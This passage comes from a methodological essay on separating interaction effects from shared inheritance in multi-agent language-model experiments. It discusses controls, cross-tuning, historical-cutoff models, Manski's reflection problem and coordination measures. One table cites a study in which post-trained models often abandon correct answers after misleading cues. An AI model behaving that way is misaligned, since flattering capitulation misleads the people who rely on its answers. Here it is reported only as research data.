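| Davidson and colleagues | Not altered | Copies or two different models | Partial, one model solved the maze alone | Maze attempt, at least 50 per mixed pair; pair of models for disputes |
| Yadav and colleagues | Not altered | The same | No, but one side of the exchange was automatic | Game, 5 per model |
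| Sachdeva and van Nuenen | Not altered | Two models, two developers | Yes, first verdicts before contact | Dilemma, 1,000 |

These studies give good evidence that models from different developers behave differently in the same task, and some evidence that different models have more disputes than copies of the same model. They also show that value prompts can change what a group of identical models does. They can't show whether models trained towards different values would compromise or fall into conflict, because Zhang and colleagues changed values but kept the same base model, while the studies that mixed models from different developers didn't change their values.

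## Which experiments can separate interaction from inheritance?

The basic safeguard is a no-interaction control. In the irrigation study, each model would answer every dilemma alone, with the same prompt and as many times as in the experiment. This control accounts for positions the models inherited from pretraining, but not for an inherited rule for updating those positions.

Besides removing the partner, the control removes most of the writing. In an experiment with 30 rounds of conversation, each model writes and rereads a great deal of text about the problem, while a model in the control writes only its answer. A solo-generation control, in which each model writes just as much without a partner, helps separate the partner's effect from the effect of writing and rereading so much text.

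### Conversation compared with writing alone

Zheng, Luo and Luu (2026), in *Social Interaction Breaks Replicate Independence in Controlled-Clone LLM Agents*, used both controls in one experiment. Their test suite, SocCogEval, runs eight copies of one model, mainly a 122-billion-parameter version of Alibaba's Qwen3. The copies divide a $10 million community grant among five areas, such as education and healthcare, in one scenario, and a company's $5 million budget for adapting to AI in the other.

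Some agents receive a private brief that frames the problem through particular values. For the company budget, one brief stresses efficiency and technology, and the other stresses the readiness and support of workers. The agents start out identical apart from these briefs.

| Condition | Briefs | What the agents do | Runs per scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open network | The same for everyone | Talk for 30 rounds, with any partner | 7 |
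| Interaction with briefs | One for each group of four | Talk for 30 rounds within their group | 8 |
| Interaction without briefs | None | Talk for 30 rounds within their group | 5 |
| Briefs alone | One for each group of four | Nothing | 5 |
| Neither | None | Nothing | 3 |
| Solo generation | One for each group of four | Write privately for 30 rounds | 5 |

In each round of interaction, the agents formed four pairs, and each pair exchanged six messages, for a total of 720 messages per run. In the solo condition, each agent wrote three private texts per round, also totaling 720 per run. Its instructions were to reason about the budget, reconsider from another angle and then update its view, without addressing or imagining another person.

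The main outcome was not agreement. Before and after the 30 rounds, each agent completed the BFI-10, a ten-question personality inventory that gives a score from 1 to 5 on each of five traits. If $s_f$ is an agent's score on trait $f$, its drift is

$$d = \sum_{f=1}^{5} \left| s_f^{\text{after}} - s_f^{\text{before}} \right|.$$

Zheng and colleagues chose a questionnaire unrelated to budgets to find out whether conversation changes an agent's answers on other subjects too.

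| | Community grant | Company budget |
|---|---|---|
| Average drift, briefs alone | 0.76 | 0.71 |
| Average drift, solo generation | 1.45 | 1.43 |
| Average drift, interaction with briefs | 1.68 | 1.63 |
| Interaction minus briefs alone | +0.917 (p = 0.0008) | +0.912 (p = 0.0039) |
| Solo generation minus briefs alone | +0.688 (p = 0.016) | +0.713 (p = 0.008) |
| Interaction minus solo generation | +0.230 (p = 0.14) | +0.200 (p = 0.39) |

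Writing without a partner reproduced 75% of the effect in one scenario and 78% in the other. The remaining difference, attributable to having a partner, is not statistically significant in either scenario. Its 95% confidence intervals are −0.03 to +0.48 and −0.10 to +0.51, so partners may have contributed anything from nothing to more than half of the total effect.

Zheng and colleagues attribute the drift to interaction. This is correct if interaction means the total effect of letting the agents talk, including the effect of everything they write while talking. But readers could easily conclude from the title that the agents influenced each other, which the solo control supports only weakly. The no-interaction control alone would not have revealed the difference between these two claims.

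Part of every drift score is noise, because the formula ignores the direction of a change and so counts random variation between two attempts at the questionnaire as drift. This is why agents that did nothing between attempts scored about 0.7. When the questionnaire was repeated without random sampling, these agents' drift fell to zero, and the interacting agents drifted by 1.23 and 1.09. The researchers did not repeat it for the solo agents, so we don't know how the solo comparison would look without the noise.

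A different measure, closer to agreement, suggests that interaction does have an effect. Every five rounds, the researchers asked the agents about their beliefs and compared the wording of their answers, subtracting the overlap between agents in different groups from the overlap between agents in the same group. Between rounds 5 and 30, this difference rose from 0.059 to 0.087 among interacting agents in the grant scenario and hardly changed among solo agents (0.026 to 0.024). In the company scenario, it rose from 0.040 to 0.067 with interaction and fell from 0.020 to 0.004 without. Some of this is just vocabulary that conversation partners pick up from each other. Still, writing alone explained most of the personality drift but none of the convergence in wording, so a cross-value study should run the solo control on the same outcome it reports.

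The experiment is only indirectly relevant to cross-value studies because all eight agents were copies of one model, and agents with different briefs never talked to each other. Conversation among agents with the same brief moved the two groups apart. In the grant scenario, their allocations to education differed by about 7 percentage points more than with the briefs alone.

The effect also varied widely between models. Averaged over the two scenarios, interaction added 3.13 to Qwen3-VL-32B's drift and 0.09 to GPT-4.1-mini's. These averages come from three runs per condition and scenario, and only these two models had a solo control.

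### Counting runs instead of agents

Eight runs of eight agents give 64 drift scores, but not 64 independent ones. Agents in a run read each other's messages, so one odd remark in the second round can affect several of them. If the scores of agents in the same run correlate at $\rho$, then $n$ agents in runs of eight carry about as much information as

$$\frac{n}{1 + 7\rho}$$

independent agents. With $\rho = 0.129$, the highest correlation that Zheng and colleagues estimated, 40 agents are worth about 21.

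That highest correlation comes from the grant scenario with briefs alone, where the agents never communicated. The two estimates for interacting agents were −0.079 and 0.034. So these correlations don't show that conversation made the agents dependent on each other, although estimates from five to eight runs are very imprecise. The design gives a better reason to treat the run as the unit of analysis. Agents could influence each other only within a run, so only the runs are independent, whatever the agents did.

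Whether agents or runs are treated as independent makes a big difference to the strength of the evidence. For the grant scenario, treating every agent as independent gives a p-value below 0.0000001 for the effect of interaction, while treating every run as independent gives about 0.0008. Zheng and colleagues calculated the second value from the eight interaction runs and the five runs with briefs alone. There are 1,287 ways to choose which five of these 13 runs get the label "briefs alone". Every interaction run had a higher average drift than every run with briefs alone, so the real labels give the most extreme of the 1,287 results, and the p-value is 1/1,287.

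With three runs per condition, the same method has only 20 ways to assign the labels, so the smallest possible two-sided p-value is 0.10. A study of that size can't reach the usual 5% threshold, however large the effect is.

In the irrigation study, a run would be one conversation between the two models. If the models discuss 50 dilemmas in one conversation, with the earlier ones still in context, those 50 answers belong to a single run. Starting a new conversation for each dilemma puts each answer in a separate run.

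### Crossing the base model with the value objective

Neither control shows whether an effect comes from the models' values or from their base models. In the irrigation study, the need model and the merit model differ in both. To separate them, a researcher can give each of two base models each of two value objectives. This produces four models, and pairing them in every possible way, including each with a copy of itself, produces ten pairs of four types. The numbers below are invented:

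| Type of pair | Agreement before talking | Agreement after talking | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same base, same values | 80% | 90% | 10 points |
| Same base, different values | 70% | 76% | 6 points |
| Different base, same values | 74% | 84% | 10 points |
| Different base, different values | 66% | 72% | 6 points |

In this example, conversation raises agreement by 10 points when the models' values match and by 6 when they differ. Sharing a base model doesn't change these gains, but models with different bases agree less before the conversation, by 6 points when their values match and by 4 when they don't.

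Suppose a researcher compared only final agreement between copies of one model (90%) and between two companies' models with different values (72%). The researcher could easily attribute the 18-point difference to conflicting values, even though 14 of those points existed before the models interacted and some of those 14 came from the base models.

The conclusion depends on the scale, though. The copies started with 20% disagreement and removed half of it, while the other pairs with the same values started with 26% and removed 38% of it. Measured as a share of initial disagreement, conversation helped models with different bases less. Researchers should choose a scale before the experiment, because pairs that already agree on most dilemmas have less room to gain.

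The design can also reveal an update rule specific to one base model. If pairs with different bases had gained 6 and 2 points instead of 10 and 6, the smaller gains would have meant that a common base helps models agree through conversation, possibly because models with the same base respond to each other in compatible ways. But the design can't detect a rule that both bases learned from the same web text, because such a rule would raise the gain in every row. It could account for all 6 points gained by the pair with nothing else in common.

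Itzhak and colleagues used the same layout, which they call cross-tuning, to study cognitive biases, though they tested each model alone. Their three runs per combination differed only in the random seed, the number that determines the random parts of training. Some biases were close to zero with one seed and much stronger with another. A cross-value study therefore needs more than one copy of each model, because a single merit model might turn out unusually stubborn by chance.

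Detecting a 4-point difference in gains also takes many dilemmas. If conversation changes whether the models agree in a fifth of dilemmas, counting changes in both directions, the researcher needs roughly 1,000 dilemmas for each type of pair before that difference is twice its standard error. The researcher would still need more base models to show that the result holds beyond these two.

### Tests for an inherited update rule

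If models agree more after talking, a researcher can keep one model fixed and swap its partner. Suppose the need model gives up its first answer in 15% of dilemmas when it talks to the merit model. If it gives up just as many answers to other partners that disagree with it equally often, the merit model's values probably weren't the reason. With several models in all possible pairings, the researcher can write the rate at which model $i$ gives way to model $j$ as

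$$y_{ij} = \mu + a_i + b_j + c_{ij}.$$

Here $\mu$ is the average rate of yielding, $a_i$ is how much more than average model $i$ yields to any partner, $b_j$ is how much more than average partners yield to model $j$, and $c_{ij}$ is the effect specific to the pair. If the average is 10%, the need model yields 3 points more than average, and the merit model's partners yield 2 points more than average, we should expect the need model to yield to the merit model 15% of the time, even without any special relation between need and merit. Partner swaps can thus rule out the claim that a result is specific to two value objectives, but not a tendency common to all the models, because that becomes part of $\mu$.

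Replaying messages from another conversation tests whether the models need to respond to each other. The researcher records what the merit model wrote to someone else about the same dilemma and shows it to the need model. If the need model changes its answer as often as with a live partner, reading the messages is enough, and it would be wrong to say the two models worked out a compromise together. The researcher can then replay messages about a different dilemma, such as the laboratory budget. Any change that remains can't be a response to arguments about the farms. Replayed replies may refer to things the need model never wrote, so opening messages work best. A researcher who has only transcripts can try something similar by shuffling them.

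Including a committed minority, a few agents that never change their position, can rule out a fixed script, as in the naming game, but not an inherited habit of following persistent partners. It is more informative to test minorities that push in opposite directions. If two agents out of 24 can move a group to equal shares but it takes ten to move it away again, the models' lean towards equal shares still influences them during the conversation.

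Another test starts the same models from opposite positions. Suppose some pairs begin with an average confidence of 0.3 that equal shares are fair, and others with 0.7. After the discussion, the first pairs average 0.80 and the second 0.84. The share of the starting difference that survives is

$$\frac{0.84 - 0.80}{0.7 - 0.3} = 0.1.$$

If the value is near 0, the models ended at nearly the same point wherever they started, which rules out a compromise between their starting positions. A value near 1 rules out a drift that erases those positions. The researcher has to assign the starting positions, for example by inserting an earlier answer into the transcript, and a model may abandon that answer because it would not have given it on its own. The researcher should therefore also give the same inserted answers to models without a partner.

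Finally, researchers can invent a game that has no precedent in the corpus, so that the models can't recall a published result. Barrie and Törnberg doubt that disguising a familiar game is enough. Replacing its options with unusual Unicode characters, for instance, probably wouldn't stop a model from recognising its structure. But they also point out that it is difficult to invent a completely new game that still captures some interesting human behaviour. They suggest measuring how predictable the prompt is to a model, since familiar text should be more predictable, but they consider it an open question whether this would work for simulations of this kind. Even in a truly new game, models would still have general habits, such as repeating what worked last time.

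All these tests measure how a model responds, without showing whether it learned to respond that way in pretraining or later. Repeating them on base models would help, although one family could give a misleading answer. *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases* counted how often models gave up a correct answer because of a misleading cue:

| Model family | Base model | After post-training |
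|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11 | about 5,950 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 62 | about 5,220 |
| Mistral 7B | 95 | about 5,630 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 280 | about 7,150 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 5,580 | about 3,680 |

Testing only Qwen would suggest that models learn to give way in pretraining, but the other four families suggest the opposite. Alibaba used post-trained models to prepare Qwen's pretraining data, which may explain the exception, but comparing these versions can't confirm it.

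### Can models start without a common inheritance?

The most direct experiment would be to pretrain one model on several different corpora, which Itzhak and colleagues considered but dismissed as costly and unrealistic. A cheaper first step is to inspect the open training data of models such as OLMo and measure how much of it two models share, although this doesn't remove the overlap.

In small experiments, researchers can control precisely how much training data two models share. Li, Vu and colleagues (2025) did this in *Exploring Causes of Representational Similarity in Machine Learning Models*, varying the proportion of training examples that two models had in common. They trained image models as well as small language models, which learned from Shakespeare or simple children's stories. Models that shared more data generally had more similar representations, the lists of numbers by which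 a model encodes its inputs. But Li and colleagues also cite earlier work in which models trained on separate sets of images of the same kind, such as faces, were still quite similar. Training two models on separate halves of the web might therefore not make them much less alike, because both halves would contain the same sorts of writing about fair shares.

Text from before a cut-off year differs much more from what current models read. These are three of the larger models trained from scratch on such text:

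| Model | Cut-off | Parameters | Training text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranke-4B (a family of models) | 1913 to 1946 | 4 billion | 80 billion tokens |
| TypewriterLM | 1913 | 7.24 billion | 54 billion tokens |
| talkie-1930 | 1930 | 13 billion | 260 billion tokens |

The figures for Ranke-4B come from *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026), which also introduces a corpus of 3.1 billion words of pre-1918 Polish and models trained on it. *Lüshi-1840* (2026) does something similar for Classical Chinese. Other models have recent cut-offs. ChronoGPT has a version for each year from 1999 to 2024, which its developers built so that a forecasting model can't have read about the future. These versions wouldn't be independent partners, because the 2024 version could learn from everything available to the 1999 version.

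The most useful pair of models for a cross-value study may already exist. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes a model trained on text from before 1931. The project's model page, *talkie 13b* (talkie-lm), also offers a modern model for controlled comparisons, with the same architecture and the same amount of training compute. The two can exchange messages in English although they learned from very different text, apart from any old books in the modern corpus. A Polish model and a Classical Chinese one would share even less text, but they would need a translator, and using a modern language model for that could bring back the common inheritance.

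Historical models are also much weaker than current ones. In *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) trained TypewriterLM, which answered 43.3% of easy school science questions correctly, compared with 55.8% for talkie-1930 and 77.4% for Qwen3-4B, a modern model with fewer parameters than either. The wording of a test also affects scores. When the researchers rewrote questions about everyday scenes in the style of around 1800, TypewriterLM's score rose from 36.2% to 40.0% and Qwen3-4B's fell from 66.2% to 54.0%. An irrigation dilemma written in modern prose could therefore put the older model at a disadvantage before the negotiation starts.

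Some modern text also gets into the training data. TypewriterLM had learned about the founding of Czechoslovakia in 1918 and the US Civil Rights Act of 1964. Luo and colleagues traced both to journals and similar series that began before 1913, whose later volumes were labelled with the first volume's date. In their test of historical events, every model showed such leaks for under 1% of events after the cut-off. But the post-trained versions of TypewriterLM could correctly date and explain at most 6.2% of events before the cut-off, so the test may also miss some of what they learned about later events. Luo and colleagues add that modern social values could leak in as well, and that these are harder to detect than facts. Leaked values would be a more serious problem than leaked facts for a cross-value study.

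Post-training can also reintroduce the shared inheritance. The example answers for talkie-1930 came from old etiquette manuals, letter-writing guides and encyclopedias, but a language model then judged its replies in further training. Luo and colleagues were stricter, accepting an answer only if its words, apart from common function words such as "the", came from a passage published before 1913. Even so, a modern Claude model wrote the questions for the first 1,000 answers, and a language model selected which examples to keep. Anyone giving such a model a value objective would have to take similar care, perhaps by training it on arguments about need and merit from its own period.

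### Would separately trained models still agree?

Some evidence suggests that models can become alike without being trained on the same documents. *Brains and language models converge on a shared conceptual space* (2025) compared versions of BERT, an older kind of language model, trained separately on English, Chinese and French. The three models represented meanings in partly similar ways, though none had learned to translate. But they had the same architecture, and text in different languages often describes the same things.

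Two models may agree for reasons other than shared text. They may have learned the same facts from different sources, both reasoned correctly, or have the same architecture. The Platonic representation hypothesis is a well-known version of the first explanation. It holds that models come to represent the world in similar ways as they improve, because there is only one world to represent. *Displacement Geometry Captures Platonic Shared Reality Across Models and Modalities* (2026) defends a form of this idea but concedes that today's large models cannot have completely independent training data. It leaves open how to separate the effect of shared data from that of a shared world.

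Researchers disagree about how much architecture contributes to the similarity between models. One way to find out is to compare untrained models. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) found that the representations of untrained models were more alike (0.864 on a scale from 0 to 1) than those of trained models (0.612). It concludes that much of the similarity comes from architecture and that training makes models less alike. *Displacement Geometry Captures Platonic Shared Reality Across Models and Modalities*, however, found almost no similarity between untrained models. The two studies measured similarity differently, so both results may be correct, but neither settles how much architecture contributes in general.

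The training task can affect how similar models become, separately from the data. Li and colleagues trained pairs of image models on identical pictures of coloured shapes and digits, and changed only which features the models had to name. The more these tasks overlapped, the more similar the models' representations became. Nearly all language models are pretrained to predict the next word, so models trained on separate corpora would still share a training task.

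Even models that differ only in their random seed don't always become more alike during training. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (2025) compared such models and found that their predictions became more alike for frequent words and function words, but for other words could end up less alike than before training.

These studies compare internal representations or next-word predictions, and similar representations don't have to lead to similar decisions. *Convergence Without Understanding* argues that language models represent their inputs alike but process them quite differently afterwards. So these studies don't show whether separately trained models would divide the water in the same way. Even if the models all chose equal shares, they might not have learned to do so from reading that people usually split things equally. Equal shares are the obvious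 split when there is no reason to favour either farm, so a model could arrive at them by reasoning.

A reasonable first experiment would be to give the irrigation dilemmas to talkie-1930 and its modern counterpart separately. If both favoured equal shares, shared documents could hardly be the main reason, though their common architecture could still contribute, as could a custom that people have followed since before 1931. If only the modern model favoured equal shares, the likely cause would be its newer text or its post-training, and comparing the two base models would help show which.

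## What can be learned from records of interaction alone?

All of these experiments require someone to run the models again, which is often impossible with records of deployed agents. Suppose two water companies let the need model and the merit model negotiate for a year and keep only the transcripts. By the time a researcher reads them, both developers have withdrawn those versions of the models, so nobody can test what either would have decided alone. Social scientists have long faced the same difficulty, because they can't return two people to the time before the two met.

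### The reflection problem

Manski (1991), in *Identification of Endogenous Social Effects*, a working paper that became a well-known journal article in 1993, asks when records of behaviour can show that people influence each other. One of its examples is a teenager who leaves a school that many others also leave. Economists distinguish three explanations, and each has a counterpart in the irrigation logs:

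| Effect | In the school | In the irrigation logs |
|---|---|---|
| Endogenous | Other students' leaving makes this student more likely to leave | The merit model's proposal makes the need model more likely to accept it |
| Contextual | Other students' family income affects this student, whether or not they leave | The merit model's name or style affects the need model, whatever it proposes |
| Correlated | The students have the same teachers or similar backgrounds | Both models learned from similar text, or the dilemma favours one answer |

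Positions that models inherit from a common corpus are correlated effects. An inherited update rule, however, is part of the endogenous effect, because it determines how strongly one model responds to another. Even perfect measurements of all three effects would not separate the rule's influence from the rest of the endogenous effect.

Manski called this the reflection problem. In a 2006 lecture, *Identification Problems in the Social Sciences and Life*, he compares it to watching a person and their mirror image move at almost the same time. Without knowing something about optics, we couldn't tell which one causes the other's movements, however often we watched.

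A little algebra shows why more data doesn't help. Let $y_i$ be agent $i$'s final position and $z_i$ a fixed trait, such as how strongly its training favoured equality. Write $\bar y$ and $\bar z$ for the averages in its group, and suppose that

$$y_i = \beta \bar y + \gamma \bar z + \delta z_i.$$

Here $\beta$ is the endogenous effect, $\gamma$ the contextual effect and $\delta$ the effect of the agent's own trait. Averaging over the group gives $\bar y = (\gamma+\delta)\bar z/(1-\beta)$, and putting this back into the equation gives

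$$y_i = \delta z_i + \frac{\gamma + \beta\delta}{1-\beta}\,\bar z.$$

We can determine $\delta$ and the fraction from the records, but not $\beta$ and $\gamma$ separately. With $\delta = 1$, the fraction equals 1 if $\beta = 0.5$ and $\gamma = 0$, and also if $\beta = 0$ and $\gamma = 1$. Agents that respond strongly to each other's positions can therefore produce the same records as agents that ignore those positions.

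Manski also shows that a researcher who doesn't know which people form a group can't discover this from their behaviour. Suppose four agents ask for 70, 50, 40 and 20 units of water. If we group them as (70, 50) and (40, 20), the averages are 60 and 30, and a line that predicts each agent's request from its group's average has a slope of exactly 1. Grouping them as (70, 40) and (50, 20) gives the same slope, as does any grouping whose averages differ from each other, so the slope is not evidence that the agents influence one another.

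Logs of language models avoid many of these problems. They show who talked to whom and in what order, so we know that the merit model's third message can't have affected the need model's second. But the problems return if the logs include only final decisions, or if agents also read web pages or shared notes that other agents wrote. Correlated effects remain a problem even when the logs are complete.

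### Do similar models meet more often?

Shalizi and Thomas (2010), in *Homophily and Contagion Are Generically Confounded in Observational Social Network Studies*, consider records that show contacts and timing. They imagine two friends, Ian and Joey, who both jump off a bridge. Joey may have inspired Ian to jump. The two may instead have become friends because both seek thrills, an example of homophily, the tendency of similar people to form ties. Or they may both have been on a bridge that was collapsing.

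Homophily, the tendency of similar people to become friends, can look exactly like influence. If Joey jumped off a bridge yesterday, he is probably a thrill-seeker. His friend Ian is then probably one too, and thrill-seekers are likely to jump today. Joey's jump therefore predicts Ian's even if Ian never heard about it. Controlling for Ian's past behaviour doesn't solve the problem, because that behaviour reveals only part of the trait. Shalizi and Thomas prove that, as long as the trait is unobserved, no amount of data can distinguish homophily from influence without strong further assumptions.

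For language models, the trait is whatever training left in the model, and the tie is a conversation. But the need model and the merit model weren't paired by their own choice, and they would share a pretraining corpus even if they never talked, so shared pretraining is closer to the collapsing bridge example. *Challenges to estimating contagion effects from observational data* (2017) describes a related problem called environmental confounding, in which people with ties also share surroundings that affect them both.

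This difference gives researchers an extra comparison. Shalizi and Thomas describe an approach by Elwert and Christakis that uses a third person who resembles the first person as much as the friend does, but who can't have influenced the first person. In the logs, this could be a merit model that discussed the same dilemma in another conversation. Suppose the need model's final answer matches its own partner's opening proposal in 80% of cases and the other merit model's proposal in 72%. The 8-point difference is an estimate of how much contact increased the match rate, if the two proposals came from equally similar models facing equally similar cases. That condition may not hold in real deployments. If a company mostly connects its agents to its own other agents, or sends hard cases to one particular pair, similarity and contact are correlated again.

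One model's earlier positions can also predict another's later ones better than the reverse when neither influences the other. Christakis and Fowler treated a similar asymmetry as evidence of influence in a study of obesity, using friendships that only one person had reported. They reasoned that if the friends merely resembled each other, each should predict the other equally well. Shalizi and Thomas tested this argument on 400 simulated people who had no influence on each other, but who tended to befriend people like themselves and to name friends whose trait was near the middle of the range. In about 77% of 5,000 simulations, the two apparent effects differed in the direction that would suggest influence, compared with about half expected by chance. In the irrigation logs, the merit model might likewise appear to lead the need model only because both drift towards equal shares and the merit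 model drifts sooner.

Shalizi and Thomas suggest another test, which ignores the ties between people. The researcher repeatedly splits everyone into two random halves and checks whether one half's past helps predict the other half's future. In their setting, it helps only if people influence each other, though the test may rarely detect that influence. With language models, the test would probably indicate influence where there is none, because two halves of a population trained on similar text resemble each other even without contact.

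### When copying looks like a difference in values

Interaction can also be mistaken for inheritance. In another simulation by Shalizi and Thomas, each person had a fixed trait and initially chose between two options by tossing a coin. People with the same trait were more likely to be connected. At each step, one person copied a random neighbour's choice or, very rarely, did the opposite. The trait had no effect on anyone's choice but soon predicted it, because copying made neighbours' choices alike and neighbours tended to share the trait. Within one run, the association between trait and choice reversed and was statistically significant in both directions.

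Suppose one company deploys a hundred need agents that mostly talk to each other, and another does the same with merit agents. Each group has to choose between two equally good watering schedules. If agents copying each other leaves most need agents on one schedule and most merit agents on the other, a researcher could easily attribute the difference to their values. The analogy is imperfect because a hundred copies of one model would probably start with similar leanings rather than independent, random ones. But conversation within each company can amplify a small initial difference, as it did in the naming games.

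### Galton's problem

In 1888, the anthropologist Edward Tylor presented a comparison of customs in many societies to the Anthropological Institute. Francis Galton objected that the societies might not be independent cases, because some could have inherited a custom from common ancestors or borrowed it from neighbours. Similarly, if a researcher asks two people in one household whether they watch television, their responses are closer to one independent answer than two.

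Tylor treated both common descent and borrowing as nuisances, but a cross-value study sets out to examine borrowing, so only common descent is a nuisance. Galton's problem also arises between pairs of models as well as within them. If ten pairs from different companies all compromise, they may provide much less evidence than ten independent results.

Researchers can allow for this if they know how strongly the results correlate. Suppose there are three results, two of them from closely related pairs of models and correlated at 0.8, and the third unrelated to both. If $\Sigma$ is the table of correlations and $\mathbf{1}$ a column of ones, the number of independent results they are worth is

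$$\mathbf{1}^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}\mathbf{1} = \frac{2}{1.8} + 1 \approx 2.1.$$

The most precise average gives the unrelated result a weight of about 47% and each of the other two about 26%. This weighting makes the stated uncertainty more accurate, but it doesn't remove any agreement that all three pairs inherited from shared pretraining.

### Discounting agreement between relatives

A researcher could also try to subtract the agreement that related models would have shown anyway. This requires estimating how closely related the models are. Developers seldom disclose enough about training, so the estimate would have to come from the models' outputs.

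The item response models described earlier offer one way to do this. Jo and colleagues measured the correlation between two models after allowing for the difficulty of each question, and this correlation can serve as a rough relatedness score, $r$. One version of their analysis grouped models by developer and family, so outputs carry some trace of ancestry.

Next, the researcher would examine pairs that answered similar dilemmas but never talked to each other, and fit a line to their agreement:

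$$\text{expected agreement} = a + b\,r.$$

If $a$ is 60% and $b$ is 40 points, a pair with $r = 0.3$ should agree in 72% of dilemmas without contact. If such a pair agrees in 86% after talking, its ancestry, as measured by $r$, doesn't explain the additional 14 points.

The score is the weakest part of the correction. It may be low only because the researcher compared too few kinds of model, as happened when Jo and colleagues analysed OpenAI's models alone. Relatedness on exam questions may also differ from relatedness on questions of fairness. And a researcher who based the score on the conversations themselves would count successful persuasion as ancestry, so the answers used for the score have to come from outside those conversations.

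The correction also can't measure how much agreement all the models inherited from the common corpus. This shared inheritance raises agreement at every value of $r$, so $a$ includes it along with the effect of the dilemmas.

If the models are still available, the researcher can give them the irrigation dilemmas, which is better than any correction. Relatedness scores are mainly useful for withdrawn models whose answers to old benchmarks survive.

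### Can patterns over time reveal coordination?

If agents make many moves, the order of the moves provides further evidence. *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Riedl, 2025) uses that order to test whether a group of agents behaves as more than a collection of individuals.

In the main experiments, ten copies of GPT-4.1 each guessed a whole number from 0 to 50, and the ten guesses had to add up to a hidden target. The agents couldn't send messages or see each other's guesses, and didn't know how many others there were. After each round, they learned only whether the total was too high or too low. In Riedl's example, the target is 55. If all ten agents guess 5, the total is 50, and if all guess 6, it is 60. Agents that always make the same guess as each other will keep alternating between these totals and never reach 55, so some have to guess higher than others.

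Riedl's main tool is mutual information, which measures in bits how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. Time-delayed mutual information does this for the present and a later moment, here the next round. For two agents with current guesses $X_i$ and $X_j$, Riedl splits the information about their joint next move, $T$, into four parts:

$$I(\{X_i, X_j\}; T) = \text{Unique}_i + \text{Unique}_j + \text{Redundant} + \text{Synergistic}.$$

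Unique information comes from only one of the agents. Redundant information is available from either, as when both always make the same guess. Synergistic information is available only from both guesses together. For example, if what happens next depends only on whether one agent is high while the other is low, we can't predict it from either guess alone but can predict it fully from both. To keep the estimates manageable, Riedl measured each guess relative to a tenth of the target and recorded only whether it was high or low.

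A different measure concerns the group's total error, $V$:

$$S = I(V_t; V_{t+1}) - \sum_{k} I(X_{k,t}; V_{t+1}).$$

$S$ is positive if the current error provides more information about the next error than the agents' individual guesses do when their contributions are summed. Riedl notes that redundancy can make $S$ negative even when there is synergy. If the current error provides 1 bit of information about the next error, and so does the guess of each of ten identical agents, $S$ is 1 − 10 = −9. Models that inherited the same habits could easily produce a low score, so a low score is not evidence that they are independent.

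Riedl ran 200 groups with each of three prompts. The plain prompt explained the game. The persona prompt also gave each agent a character, such as a quantum computing engineer from Serbia. The third prompt added an instruction to think about what others might guess. All three told the agents to start with binary search, which means guessing the midpoint of the remaining range.

| Measure | Plain | Persona | Persona and thinking about others |
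|---|---|---|---|
| Groups with significant synergy between pairs of agents | 37% | 44% | 18% |
| Test of $S$ across groups (p-value) | 1.5 × 10⁻¹⁶ | 6.6 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.02 |
| Test of how well three agents jointly predict the next error (p-value) | 0.97 | 0.85 | 3.5 × 10⁻¹⁴ |

Riedl concludes that all three prompts produced synergy, but that only the third turned the agents into a stable group with complementary roles. The last row supports the claim about stability. Under the third prompt, three agents predicted the next error no better than the best pair among them, which Riedl interprets as agents aligning with the group's overall behaviour. More groups also contained agents with lasting differences. But the evidence for synergy was weakest under this prompt, and the three prompts did not differ significantly in how often groups found the target.

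The synergy results also depend on the baseline. Riedl repeated the pairwise test with three levels of guess instead of two. With linear trends removed, synergy was significant under the first two prompts but not the third (p = 0.99). Riedl then used a baseline of simple programs that run binary search without coordinating, and synergy was significant only under the third prompt (p = 0.025). This baseline is more useful for questions about inheritance because it shows what agents with the same update rule would do if none of them adapted to the others.

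Riedl also tested four other models. Groups of Llama 3.1 8B found the target in at most 14% of games. Qwen3 agents often got stuck in their own reasoning because they couldn't reconcile binary search with feedback that depended on other agents' changing guesses. Ten copies with this problem would look like a group that couldn't cooperate, even though each copy failed in the same way.

### What do the shuffles remove?

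Riedl recalculated these measures on shuffled records to find out how large they would be by chance. Only the amount above the shuffled result counts as evidence of coordination. This comparison removes the effect of any inherited similarity that remains in the shuffled records, but a similarity that shuffling destroys will still look like coordination.

One shuffle randomly reassigns the guesses in each round among the agents. The total stays the same, but an agent that always guessed high no longer does. The other shuffle changes the timing, and Riedl describes it in two ways. The main text says that it keeps each agent's own behaviour over time but disrupts its alignment with the others, which suggests shifting each agent's record separately. The appendix says that it moves short blocks of rounds for all agents together, so that guesses from the same round stay together. The two versions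 treat inherited similarity differently:

| What the models inherited | Reassign guesses among agents | Shift each agent separately | Move blocks for all agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same constant position | Removed | Removed | Removed |
| The same reaction at the same moment | Removed | Survives | Removed |
| The same sequence of moves over many rounds | Removed | Survives | Mostly survives |
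| Lasting differences between base models | Survives | Removed | Removed |

These entries follow from how the shuffles work, but Riedl didn't test them. The case in the last row never arose because every group used copies of one model, but it would matter in a cross-value study. If the merit model's base version always asks for more water than the need model's, reassigning their requests destroys that pattern, so the difference looks like a role that developed during the negotiation.

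The second row matters most for shared update rules. Suppose a drought warning reaches both models, and both respond by proposing equal shares. Shifting their records separately breaks the match, so the test would indicate coordination between two models that had only read the same warning. Shifting both records together avoids this error. Riedl also removes straight-line trends from each agent's record, which corrects for steady drift but not for a shared habit such as demanding a lot early and conceding late.

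### How much could better records settle?

Researchers can report a range of possible answers when the data don't support an exact one. Manski recommends first working out what the data imply without any assumptions, then adding assumptions one at a time. Stronger assumptions narrow the range but make it less credible.

Suppose the irrigation logs show that the models reached agreement in 86% of dilemmas. Without contact, they might have agreed in anything from 0% to 100%, so the conversation may have changed agreement by anything from −14 to +86 points. But conversation logs usually contain some answers from before contact, because the model that speaks first hasn't yet read anything from its partner. If the companies choose the first speaker at random, the opening messages show how often each model proposes equal shares unprompted. If each does so in 90% of dilemmas, they would disagree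 in at most 20% without contact, so they would agree in between 80% and 100%.

| What the researcher knows or assumes | Effect of conversation on agreement |
|---|---|
| Final agreement only | −14 to +86 points |
| Opening messages as well | −14 to +6 points |
| Conversation never lowers overall agreement | 0 to +6 points |
| The models' unprompted choices are independent | +4 points |

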